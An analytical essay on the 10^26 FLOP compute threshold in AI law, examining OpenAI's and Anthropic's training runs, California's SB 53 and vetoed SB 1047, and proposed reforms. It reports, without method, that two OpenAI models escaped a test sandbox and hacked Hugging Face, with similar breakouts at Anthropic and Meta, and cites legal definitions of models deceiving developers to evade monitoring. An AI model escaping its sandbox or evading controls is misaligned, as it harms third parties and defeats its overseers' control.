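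The saving applies only to the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Final runs were a fairly small part of this spending. At values near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges (70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour), GPT-4.5's final run would have cost about $400 million, or 8% of the 2024 total.

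OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and perhaps got an even better model. But in reinforcement learning the model attempts many tasks, and each attempt takes longer and costs more with a larger model. OpenAI would have needed more experiments than it had compute or time for, or more high-quality training tasks than it had collected.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave Kantrowitz a similar account in April 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said that OpenAI used to focus on raw pretraining but had learned over the previous two years to balance it against how well a model runs in use, partly because reinforcement learning depends on running the model. He did not mention any law. Kantrowitz had asked whether huge training runs were still necessary, so Brockman had no particular reason either to hide a legal motive or to bring one up.

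GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, lists OpenAI's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. Many people also found the model disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

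tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as that trend predicted for its size, or better, so the extra pretraining had not exactly failed. But OpenAI could now get similar improvements for much less money through post-training.

### What the chip shortage explains

If OpenAI had kept to its old pattern of 100 times more compute per generation, GPT-5 would have needed at least 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Josh You's minimum for such a run was 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. The standard formula gives a higher number for a three-month run on H100s at 40% utilisation:

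10^27 ÷ (90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 320,000 chips

Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users. That would leave about 280,000 chips for all training and experiments, so even the minimum of 200,000 would have used most of them for months. You called such a plan "pretty irresponsible". The chips were also spread across different sites, and only xAI's Colossus was thought to be large enough for such a run at a single site.

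The shortage explains why OpenAI didn't train GPT-5 with 10^27 FLOP, but not why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. Repeating a run of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP over three months would have taken about 68,000 H100s, or 14% of OpenAI's chips. The company could probably have done that if it had thought the result was worth the money and the wait.

The wait mattered because OpenAI was under pressure to release a new model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since at least November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Another pretraining run of several months, followed by reinforcement learning, would have pushed the release well past the summer of 2025.

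OpenAI may also have had technical trouble with pretraining. *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a July 2026 memo in which the research firm SemiAnalysis said OpenAI had by then overcome its pretraining problems. If that's right, GPT-5's smaller training run was partly a way around those problems.

### Whether a legal threshold could explain the drop

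President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 came out, and California's governor had not yet signed that state's law when the model was released. Even if OpenAI guessed that a state would adopt the 10^26 threshold, it could have used twice Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's training compute and still stayed below it.

The European threshold was in force, and by the same estimate GPT-5 used five times that much compute. OpenAI would have had to cut the training run by another 80% to get under it. The company had also signed the EU's code of practice, including the safety chapter, which applies only to models above the threshold.

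GPT-4.5's timing makes a legal motive for GPT-5's smaller training run even harder to believe. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training probably ran from May to September 2024, while the executive order was in force. If the hardware estimates are right, OpenAI crossed the 10^26 threshold before xAI did with Grok 3. It would be odd for a company to cross the threshold while the government required reports, then use less compute once the requirement was gone.

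OpenAI might have gained more time under EU rules by building GPT-5 on an older base model. SemiAnalysis believes the GPT-5 series still used a base from the time of GPT-4o, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. The EU gives older models two extra years to comply, but GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days too late to qualify if it had a new base. If it used the old one, OpenAI could argue that it qualifies, because versions that share a pretraining run count as one model.

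This seems a weak reason to skip a new pretraining run. OpenAI had already committed to the safety chapter, and it had been improving its reasoning models through post-training since September 2024, almost a year before the European duties began. If OpenAI had cared greatly about the deadline, it could also have released GPT-5 a week earlier.

### The return to larger runs

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that post-training could not keep producing gains with little compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and tripling it after that would take about as much additional compute as another full training run. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to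 have many more chips by then, but warned that a shortage of good text or of tasks for reinforcement learning might still limit training.

OpenAI did return to larger pretraining. In the April interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman described a model codenamed Spud as a new pretraining run that drew on about two years of research. A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company was using its first site in Abilene, Texas, to train what he expected to be the world's best model. *GPT 6*, a page that collects such statements, interprets this as a reference to GPT-6.

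GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the company had used more than 100,000 chips for pretraining for the first time, as 吕 (2026) reported in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*. That he specified pretraining matters because OpenAI could also have set a company record by doing far more reinforcement learning on an old base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits the model to big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

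The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. These are more than twice as fast as H100s, so the cluster was equivalent to over 200,000 H100s, the minimum that You had given for a run of 10^27. In early 2025 that would have been more than 40% of OpenAI's total computing power.

Brockman would not discuss the model's size or architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, so the total of nearly 10^27 FLOP remains an outside estimate. It is about 20 times the median estimate for GPT-5 and above the highest estimate for GPT-4.5.

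| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | American 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 | Executive order in force during pretraining |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 5 × 10^25 | None in force since January 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | California's law in force since January 2026 |

The economic explanation fits the sequence of releases much better than threshold avoidance does. If OpenAI had been avoiding the threshold, its runs should have been smallest while a law applied, but the smallest of the three models came out when no law applied, and the largest came out under a law with heavier duties than the executive order's. OpenAI shrank its flagship when post-training was cheap and chips were scarce. It went back to big runs when it had more chips and, if Epoch AI was right, post-training had lost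 much of its price advantage.

Astra's size is weaker evidence about companies that have never crossed 10^26, because OpenAI probably already had a model above the threshold and so had less to gain from keeping the next one below it.

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add safety tests after concluding that the model might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework, Axios reported. That threshold has nothing to do with compute. It means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

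OpenAI will probably train larger models. The SemiAnalysis memo reports that a much bigger model, codenamed Doug, is under development, and PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online after Astra. If OpenAI used all of them for as long as it trained Astra, the run would use around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 40 times the American threshold.

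## California's 10^26 law and the OpenAI incident it did not cover

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. One possible reason is that the models were below the 10^26 threshold, and if so, OpenAI may have kept them there on purpose.

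SB 53 defines a reportable incident so narrowly that the hack would probably have fallen outside the law at any model size. There is also no sign that OpenAI used less compute to avoid the law, which gives large developers little reason to do so.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's legislature first passed a 10^26 threshold in 2024, in state senator Scott Wiener's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The bill covered a model only if its training compute would also have cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The dollar figure would have risen with inflation from 2026.

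The cost test in SB 1047 would have raised the effective threshold above 10^26 operations. At the price Heim and Koessler used, $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. If operations per dollar double every two years, as they assume, $100 million would have bought about 2.9 × 10^26 by 2026, before adjusting the dollar threshold for inflation. So a company could have trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that year without SB 1047 applying.

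Before training began, a company above both thresholds would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from 2026 it would have needed a yearly outside audit. The bill capped the fine for a violation that caused serious harm at 10% of the cost of the training compute, and at 30% for later violations. For a $100 million run, those caps would be $10 million and $30 million.

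SB 1047 therefore gave developers a stronger incentive to stay below the compute threshold than any American law has since. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill also placed obligations on compute providers and auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

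Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. LexBlog quotes his call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold and no cost test, but much lighter duties.

### What SB 53 and its successors require

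Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after tech industry lobbying. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers raised the revenue test to $500 million, excluded models below the compute line, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions.

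SB 53 sorts developers by compute and then by revenue. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases the model, covering details such as its intended uses and restrictions, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Its report on each model must also summarize its risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

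According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow the same pattern, and both take effect in January 2027:

| Law | Condition besides 10^26 | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million in computing costs | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training, yearly audit | 10% of compute cost, then 30% |
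| California SB 53 | None for basic duties, $500 million revenue for the rest | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $500 million revenue | Filed disclosures, published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | $500 million revenue for the heaviest duties | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

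### What a company would save by staying below

A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would gain very little by staying below 10^26 operations. It would avoid a short report and the duty to report incidents, and SB 53's fines apply only to larger companies anyway.

Larger companies have more duties but can afford them more easily. For the smallest company in the upper tier, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Even if the Illinois audit cost $1 million a year, it would add only 0.2% more. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so they already had much of what it requires.

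The law's definitions further reduce the benefit of keeping a model below the threshold. According to the California Department of Technology, a frontier developer is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". OpenAI probably crossed 10^26 with GPT-4.5 in 2024. If so, it most likely remains a frontier developer and still needs a framework, however small its next model is. Keeping one new model below the threshold would exempt OpenAI from the report on that model and from any duty to report incidents involving it.

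Capping training compute might therefore make sense only for companies with a little over $500 million in revenue that are planning their first run slightly above 10^26 FLOP. Such a company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could avoid the whole law by using 17% less compute. No developer is publicly known to have been in that position.

### Compliance since January 2026

The public can see only part of how companies comply with SB 53. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for it. But the law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public records act, according to the digest in the California Legislature's bill text. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027.

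SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their training compute or to declare that a model is below the threshold. If a company releases a model without the report the law requires, outsiders can't easily tell whether the model was below the threshold or the company broke the law. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but no other leading developer is known to have said that its flagship falls outside California's definition.

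### Why the law did not reach the Hugging Face hack

During internal testing, the two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (an environment meant to be cut off from outside systems), reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later and that none of the incidents triggered California's law. OpenAI itself made its models' hack public. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

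That threshold is most likely the level of harm, not compute. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
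- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The models broke into a company's computers, but nobody is known to have been hurt and no damage on that scale has been reported. OpenAI had lost control of the models in the ordinary sense, but SB 53 counts a loss of control only if there is also an injury.

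The provision on deception comes closest to covering the incident. OpenAI was evaluating the models at the time, and a model that breaks out of a sandbox has got around a control. It is less clear that the model deceived OpenAI in doing so, and someone would still have to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. A cautious company might have filed a report anyway, but the state's view that none was required is understandable.

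The fact that the models were unreleased probably mattered less. OpenAI did not have to publish a report on a model it had not released. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, as the National Law Review quotes it, and the incident rules contain no exception for unreleased models. So OpenAI would have had to report the incident if someone had been injured.

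The law may still have a gap for models whose training is unfinished. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a run that it intends to take above 10^26 FLOP, but a model counts as a frontier model only if it "was trained" with that much compute. If a model planned at 3 × 10^26 FLOP escaped after 8 × 10^25 FLOP of training, the developer could argue that the incident did not involve a frontier model.

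Training compute may also have put the hack outside SB 53. All the incident rules that might apply require a frontier model, so the law would not have covered the hack if both models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. This is hard to check because OpenAI has not published the training compute of its recent models. But even if either model was above the threshold, the law's narrow definition of an incident would still have excluded the hack.

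Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have gone with his original draft, SB 1047. That bill would have done better in one respect, because it required some incidents to be reported even if nobody was injured. Under the bill text from the California Legislature, these included a model acting on its own in a way no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold plus the cost test, so it would also have missed the hack if the models fell below either one.

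### Whether a model below the line would have been a choice

Suppose the two OpenAI models were in fact below 10^26. That would not be surprising even if OpenAI had never thought about the law, because better methods have lowered the compute needed for a given capability. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, gives a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every 16 months. The Institute for Law & AI cites a nine-month doubling. Between October 2023, when the 10^26 figure entered American law, and July 2026, these rates give:

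- doubling every 16 months: 10^26 ÷ 2^(33/16) ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- doubling every nine months: 10^26 ÷ 2^(33/9) ≈ 8 × 10^24 FLOP

So by the summer of 2026, a developer could have matched the capability lawmakers had associated with 10^26 operations with less than a quarter of that compute. A model could be good enough at hacking to break into Hugging Face and still be well below California's threshold.

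Many people in 2025 expected the opposite problem, that the law would cover too many developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, predicted that growing investment could push more models over the threshold and bring in developers the law was not meant for. Both problems can occur at once, because smaller companies can reach 10^26 as computing gets cheaper, while better post-training lets the leading developers use less compute.

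Two months after the hack, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was far above the 10^26 threshold. This also makes it unlikely that the company deliberately kept the model involved in the hack below the threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, which is an easier way to deal with a law than training worse models. No publicly known internal plan set the size of either model based on SB 53.

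### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

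This definition fits the Hugging Face hack closely and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It supports the view that the main gap was in how SB 53 treats incidents. As Constantin reports it, OpenAI did not ask for a different compute threshold. If California adopted only this proposal, a company whose models were all below 10^26 would still not have to report such a hack.

The proposal would slightly increase the burden of crossing the 10^26 threshold, because developers would have to start monitoring during the training run. OpenAI may not mind, since it would have wanted to monitor its models after July anyway and Astra is far above the threshold. A company close to the threshold might object.

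### The state's reviews

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which could change the compute threshold. The department took public comments until June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of agency reports, listed no filing.

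The department can't change the number itself, unlike the European Commission, which can change the EU's. It sends recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass an amendment.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* tells the department what to consider:

- similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, with a preference for matching a federal definition where that fits the law's purpose
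- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a company can tell before training or release that the law will apply to it
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

A compute threshold meets most of these criteria better than a test of capabilities, because a company knows its planned compute before a run begins. Its main weakness is that outsiders cannot easily verify it, because developers publish so little about their models. A revenue or spending test would be easier to check from company accounts, but it would provide less information about a particular model.

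Newsom started the other process in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations in November, with advice from four outside experts.

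Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that a state review blamed reliance on the 10^26 line. He probably means this November report, since the Department of Technology's review is not due until January. If the review did find that the law failed to cover the Hugging Face hack because of the line, that would suggest the OpenAI models were below it, but would not show that OpenAI had chosen to keep them there.

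The published summary of the recommendations puts the emphasis elsewhere. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for "baseline standards that all AI companies must follow", without mentioning a compute threshold. It also proposes:

- independent testing during training, development and deployment
- wider incident reporting
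- state power to order an emergency shutdown
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input

If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the baseline standards would also apply below 10^26. It is unclear from the summary whether very small developers would be exempt.

### The case for keeping the law narrow

The Reason Foundation commentary supports SB 53 because the law requires companies to disclose information but lets them decide how to make their models safe. It concedes that a fixed 10^26 threshold will become less accurate over time, missing efficient models while still covering older, inefficient ones. It recommends regular updates and a definition that matches national and international standards, so that developers don't face different rules in every state. It also warns that quarterly summaries could become "bureaucratic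 sludge" if companies have to file them when nothing has changed.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. This is a reasonable argument for light duties but a less convincing one for a high compute threshold, since a short report would be little burden for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

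The legislature saw the compute threshold as provisional. In SB 53's findings, it accepted that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require new legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make, and describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. On that view, the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face hack was serious, because the law was meant to collect exactly that sort of evidence.

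California may change the law soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If California required independent testing and shutdown powers only above 10^26, companies would have much more to gain by training below that threshold than they do under SB 53. Using less compute would not help them avoid duties that applied to every developer.

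## The 2026 Claude models trained below 10^26

Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that some of these advanced the frontier of AI capability. If so, the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP fall below the compute threshold in every American state law on frontier AI. California's law was in force all year, so the timing is more consistent with an attempt to avoid the law than it was for GPT-5.

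Even so, Anthropic probably didn't keep the models small because of the law. It says many of them used far less than 10^26, and a developer that only wanted to stay below the threshold could have gone much closer to it. Anthropic's largest models were probably above the threshold, and the company has asked lawmakers for a lower threshold. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to check it.

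### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them much less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that McCandlish considered this important for regulation. The models below 10^26 FLOP included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities".

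According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figures include post-training. This matters because the state laws also count reinforcement learning, which can now use as much compute as pretraining.

The disclosure gives no total for any model and doesn't name the models above 10^26 FLOP. It also leaves out most of the accounting method. For example, Anthropic may or may not have counted the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned. A model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP by one method could be above 10^26 by another.

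"Most" is also a fairly weak claim, because Anthropic's range includes the small Haiku and mid-sized Sonnet models, which one would expect to be below 10^26 anyway. It is more surprising that some of its frontier models were below it too.

### Which estimates can be true together

Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 is compatible with the disclosure, because Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and McCandlish was describing 2026. The disclosure makes it more plausible that the true figure is in the lower part of Epoch AI's range, which starts at 5 × 10^25. If Anthropic could train strong Opus models below 10^26 in 2026, it may have done so the year before.

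Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of AI models on LessWrong, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the pretraining of the Opus 4 series. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered both the number of active parameters and the amount of training data per parameter. Nesov's old and new assumptions give:

- old: 650 billion parameters, 120 tokens for each ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- new: 450 billion parameters, 60 tokens for each ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

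The new figure is about what 25,000 H100 chips would do in three months at 40% utilisation. It is only 27% below the American threshold, but that closeness is not evidence of what Anthropic intended, because Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit the disclosure.

The estimates for Anthropic's largest models are higher. In the same thread, Nesov uses an estimate of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and some forum estimates for the closely related Claude Mythos are near 10^27. These estimates are also compatible with the disclosure, which allows some models to be above 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models were probably above it, and perhaps Claude Opus 5.5 as well, but that several earlier Opus models were not.

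Opus 5.5, released in September, is the most interesting case. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives these scores, along with each model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text before post-training:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
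| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.1, which came out a month earlier, so by this measure it pushed the frontier. If Opus 5.5 used less than 10^26 FLOP, one of the strongest models in the world did not meet California's definition of a frontier model. If Nesov is right that it used more, the frontier models McCandlish had in mind probably came out earlier in the year.

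A comparison with OpenAI favours Nesov's view. Anthropic gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of 176.4, and outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP. To get Claude's slightly better score with less than 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic would have needed methods about ten times as efficient. That is possible, but it would be a large advantage for one leading company to have over another. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

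### Anthropic's explanation

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published an article on the same day as McCandlish's post. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so quickly that they now account for most of the growth in capability. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

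Training compute has become a poorer guide to capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902, on OpenAI's own scale) but scored 137 to o3's 149. Most of these gains must have come from what the companies did after pretraining.

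Kaplan (2026) shares the loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to answer a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wants each company to agree not to go below certain loss levels until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan objects that such a limit would push developers towards smaller base models and more intensive reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A senior figure at a leading developer therefore expects a limit to change how companies train, although this limit is on loss rather than compute.

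The figures don't prove that better algorithms are why the models used less than 10^26 FLOP, because loss falls with more compute as well as with better methods. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress also don't fully explain how a model below 10^26 could be at the frontier in late 2026. If efficiency doubles every nine to 16 months, a run of 9 × 10^25 in September 2026 would match a run of about 2 to 4 × 10^26 in February 2025, which is slightly less than Grok 3 used. Anthropic would have needed faster progress, or large gains from reinforcement learning, to keep up with the best models 19 months later.

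Somewhat faster progress is plausible. Nesov guesses from the loss curves that new pretraining methods in 2026 helped about as much as tripling the compute would have.

Anthropic also has a financial reason to make smaller models, because it serves millions of requests and a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run. Nesov's estimates of the Opus models depend partly on what size would let Anthropic make a reasonable profit at its prices. A company could choose that size without considering the law.

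### Whether Anthropic stayed below on purpose

The evidence that Anthropic deliberately stayed below the threshold is mostly circumstantial. Anthropic knew about the threshold, released the models while California's law applied, and trained most of them with less compute than the threshold. In early 2025 it had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, so outsiders could reasonably have expected the 2026 models to cross the threshold. But a much bigger model could still be below 10^26. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts at 1.1 × 10^25, and five times that would still be under the threshold.

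Anthropic probably did not limit these models' training compute to stay below the American threshold. A company that wanted a larger model but also wanted to stay below 10^26 would have used 9 or 9.5 × 10^25. Anthropic, as quoted by backslashN, said that in many cases it used "considerably less". It had no legal reason to go that low, so something other than the American threshold must have determined the size of those models.

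Like OpenAI, Anthropic would have gained little by keeping an Opus model below 10^26. If its largest models were above that threshold, California's law already covered the company, so it would mainly have avoided some reports. Anthropic publishes a safety framework and safety information about its models anyway.

The disclosure is hard to explain as an effort to avoid regulation. Nobody had forced Anthropic to reveal that most of its models were below the threshold, and revealing it gives lawmakers a reason to lower the threshold. Anthropic says it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and that it expects this lower threshold to affect it more than most companies. That expectation makes sense if many of its models are between 10^25 and 10^26 and its competitors' models are larger.

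But this is less of a sacrifice than it may seem. Anthropic already has to do similar work in Europe because it signed the EU's code of practice, including the safety chapter for models above 10^25. It also stood to benefit from being seen as responsible and unusually efficient, especially as its shares had begun trading only two weeks earlier. And Anthropic may have chosen a size mainly for cost while still welcoming the reduced paperwork.

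If Kaplan is right about the future, the incentive to avoid the threshold will grow. Developers have less reason to cap a run when a smaller run means a weaker model. If a developer can stay at the frontier with 10^26 FLOP, it gives up little by stopping there, and even modest legal duties might be reason enough to do so. Companies with several good designs could then pick one below the threshold without outsiders noticing.

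### Documents that would settle it

The best evidence would be a plan Anthropic wrote before a training run, showing the sizes it considered, how good it expected each model to be, and why it chose one. If researchers had recommended 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and managers had reduced it to 9.5 × 10^25 after talking to lawyers, the company would have been avoiding the threshold. If researchers had recommended 6 × 10^25 because a larger model would cost too much to run, the law would have had no effect.

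A list of each model's total training compute would also help. Totals between 2 and 7 × 10^25 would fit Anthropic's account, while several between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 would be suspicious. The European Commission may already have some of these totals from the confidential notifications it receives about models above 10^25.

Outside evaluators could look at the records without publishing them. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will give independent evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its internal risk assessment teams have. It also proposes to report how it divides its compute among uses. That would show how much compute Anthropic uses for training overall, but not why it chose the size of a particular run.

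Such access has limits. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Anthropic would probably redact details of training runs too. An evaluator could still answer a narrow question, such as whether any planning document gives a legal threshold as a reason for a run's size, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

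### The proposal for a 10^25 line

Anthropic's proposal became a public dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft combined a 10^25 compute threshold with a $500 million revenue test. A spokesperson said the bill reflected a policy framework that Anthropic had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

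The lower threshold came with fairly narrow government powers. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators, who could be paid by the developers, would test developers and their models.

Safety advocates disliked the draft bill, which would have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now, and that Anthropic had put its business interests first. After the backlash, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A company loses less from a lower threshold if the duties above it are light,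 so the 10^25 figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic wants strict regulation.

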